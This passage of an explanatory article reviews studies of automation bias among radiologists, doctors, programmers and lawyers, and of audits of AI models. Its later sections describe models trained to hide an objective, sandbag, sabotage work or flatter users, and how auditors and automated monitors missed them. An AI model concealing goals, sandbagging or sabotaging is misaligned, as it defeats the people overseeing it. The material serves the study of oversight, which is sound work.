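| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
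|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Experience helped, but even this group misread most of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong.

The most and least experienced groups were less than three percentage points apart when the machine's suggestion was right, but almost 26 points apart when it was wrong. A hospital that compared its radiologists on ordinary work, where the machine is usually right, could hardly tell which of them would catch its mistakes.

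The experiment used a pretend AI system that was wrong in 30% of the later cases, so *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice. Real overseers could do worse, because they see fewer errors and so have less reason to be suspicious, or better, because they know that a real patient is waiting.

Other studies found that experience gave more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, some of which came with false alarms from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. But with only nine readers across three levels of experience, one expert who was unusually resistant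 to the AI's suggestions could have made a large difference.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, early-stage trainees' accuracy in choosing what to do next fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, while advanced trainees' fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

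The advanced trainees had all completed a placement in breast imaging, so the study can't separate the effect of that placement from the effect of their additional years of general training. The wrong estimates also differed by 33 to 80 percentage points from the ones that matched expert opinion. An expert may easily reject a ridiculous estimate and still accept a wrong one that is plausible.

AI advice can also lead experts to abandon correct judgements. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes 560 AI-assisted assessments in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample. They replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times and did the reverse 29 times. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

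### Doctors using language models

A language model can give reasons for a wrong answer, which may make that answer more persuasive than a number alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that looks up and cites medical sources. The physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

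With CORA, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the study's counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. The doctors gave the right final answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, and the wrong one in 67 of the 644 where it was right. So as overseers, they lowered its accuracy by about five percentage points. The questions came from public tests that the model may have seen in training, so the comparison probably overstates CORA's advantage.

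The doctors were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases without such a citation, but in only eight of 23 with one. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Even so, a citation that appears to support a wrong answer could plausibly mislead an expert, so this is a good kind of error to include in a test of overseers.

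General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions.

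Those doctors averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who got suggestions without errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points. Every participant had taken the course, so we can't tell from the trial whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

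Some clinicians trust machines too little. In a 2026 trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a language model checked clinicians' records and raised red alerts. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged about 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed it in 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions were unjustified. A company that warned its overseers only about trusting machines too much could make this problem worse.

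### Programmers and lawyers

Programmers have an advantage over doctors because they can run the machine's work and see what happens. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me* that this helps mainly with obvious failures. They gave 36 people Python tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a hidden defect but passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed these defects.

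Experienced programmers say they check AI-generated code more carefully. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 developers, years of experience correlated fairly weakly (0.27) with how closely people said they read such code. Only a quarter of the developers said they read every line before running it, and all but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

There is less evidence about lawyers, but prestige evidently doesn't prevent mistakes. The News reports that a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of America's oldest law firms, apologised to a judge for a motion with invented citations. The firm advises OpenAI on deploying AI responsibly. Checking that a case exists takes little legal skill, so the failure was probably procedural, and hiring better lawyers wouldn't have fixed it.

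### Anthropic's auditing game

Some overseers have to judge a whole model, not one answer at a time. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it.

For its 2025 game, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. According to VentureBeat, the researchers taught it about 52 invented biases that these programs might have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to conceal its objective when asked.

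Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had samples of its training data and its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and failed despite a lot of effort.

Access explains this result better than background does, but four teams is a small sample. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the chance that it would be the team without access was still one in four. VentureBeat describes all four only as teams of researchers, so there is no evidence here that the losing team was less skilled, though it may have been.

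An AI agent can play the same game many times without remembering the answer, which makes it easier to separate access from skill. Anthropic built an agent that found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, so the success rates may be too high, but the result supports the view that access mattered.

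### Newer audits

In later games, auditors with more access still sometimes failed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors examined five models. Two were sandbagging (deliberately hiding what they could do) and three were harmless. The auditors could examine the models' internals and had 160 person-hours, but they classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models.

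The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, a score they could have matched by accusing every model. The test was hard because the harmless models were meant to look suspicious. But an audit should include harmless models, because if every model were sandbagging, an auditor could get a perfect score by accusing them all.

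For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. An AI agent with ordinary chat access and ten guesses identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Its best additional tool, which sent the model many varied prompts and collected the results, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining a model's internals helped with some of the easier models but lowered the success rate on harder ones.

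Replacing a human overseer with a machine doesn't necessarily remove automation bias, since the AI auditor also showed something like it. When it could read summaries from another automated auditor, its success rate fell to 30.9%. In attempts where it read them, it questioned the model about a third as often as before, and half of those attempts tested ideas taken from the summaries.

A person did much better in a smaller test at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and compared them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models' behaviour. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to classify the five models and got them all right. Tossing a coin for each model would give that result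 about 3% of the time.

The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the damning transcripts when it read them individually, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. This is good evidence for letting overseers read the transcripts themselves, but weaker evidence for choosing experienced overseers, because nobody gave a less experienced auditor the same task. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide, and the agent would have caught them without help if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones.

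### Selecting overseers with planted errors

A company can choose overseers the same way as judges, by testing whether they catch planted errors, because a novice would look almost as good as a veteran on ordinary work.

Candidates for overseer should record their own answers before seeing the machine's, so that the company can count how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing the machine's. A candidate who does this often knows the subject but defers too easily. If a candidate's own answers are mostly wrong, they need to learn the subject first, and warnings about automation bias won't help.

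Candidates with similar scores may differ in the errors they miss. The test should therefore include errors in professional-looking work, such as a real citation that doesn't support the claim or code that passes its tests but does the wrong thing.

Planted errors are useful after hiring too. An employer could plant two errors among the 200 answers an overseer checks each day. After 20 working days the overseer would have checked 40 planted errors, about enough to tell someone who catches 80% of errors from someone who catches 50%. Software would have to remove any planted errors the overseer missed before they reached a patient or customer.

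Two planted errors in 200 is still far more than a good system would make by itself, and overseers who know about them may be more alert than usual. This makes the measurement less realistic, but the extra alertness is welcome. The company should also count false alarms, or overseers will learn to reject anything slightly odd.

### Domain knowledge and known failures

Whether an overseer needs to be a domain expert depends on how else the company could check the answer. If a program has thorough tests, a generalist can run them. But some answers are wrong only by the conventions of a field. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives the example of software that schedules aircraft maintenance only when an aircraft has reached its limits on both flying hours and cycles, although reaching either limit should be enough. The code runs perfectly, so only someone who knows the rule, or has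 it in writing, can tell that it's wrong.

Experts also need to know how the particular system fails. In the hospital example, a pharmacist has little reason to check the spelling of a drug name without knowing that a misspelling can remove a warning. Training for overseers should therefore use testers' reports, with real examples of each failure and practice in spotting new versions.

There is little direct evidence that training overseers on known failures helps them catch errors. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), law students who had come across invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had never come across one. The experience may have made them more careful, but careful students are also more likely to notice invented citations. A company could test this by training a randomly chosen half of its overseers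 on known failures, then giving all of them the same planted errors to find.

Changing what overseers see looks less promising. RSNA reports that Dratsch suggested showing the machine's confidence, but this is useful only if confidence falls when the machine is wrong. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, Meta AI had a high-confidence error rate of 31.7% while reporting an average confidence of 9.1 out of 10. Explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even with visual explanations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

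### AI assistants for overseers

An overseer can use a second AI system to check the first, but the second will also make mistakes. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) summarises research that used briefs of this kind. The checker that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. In ordinary filings, where errors are presumably rarer than in a test, an even larger share of the flags would be false.

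The checkers reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misdescribed rulings. A law firm could therefore let software confirm that each case exists and have a lawyer read what the case says. If the lawyer repeats the software's checks instead, the firm will pay twice for the same work and still miss the misdescribed rulings.

Scientists running X-ray experiments with a team of AI agents divided the work in a similar way. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The person detected only 12% of one group of agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Those percentages presumably leave out errors that nobody noticed, and only planting known errors could have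 shown how often that happened.

An assistant from a different developer may be less likely to share the first system's blind spots. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, AI reviewers found between none and all of the planted bugs, depending on the model family and how obscure the convention was. Each experiment used only five programs, too few to show which reviewer is best. A company should test the overseer alone, the assistant alone and the two together on errors it has planted itself, and keep the assistant only if the pair catches more of the serious errors without raising too many false alarms.
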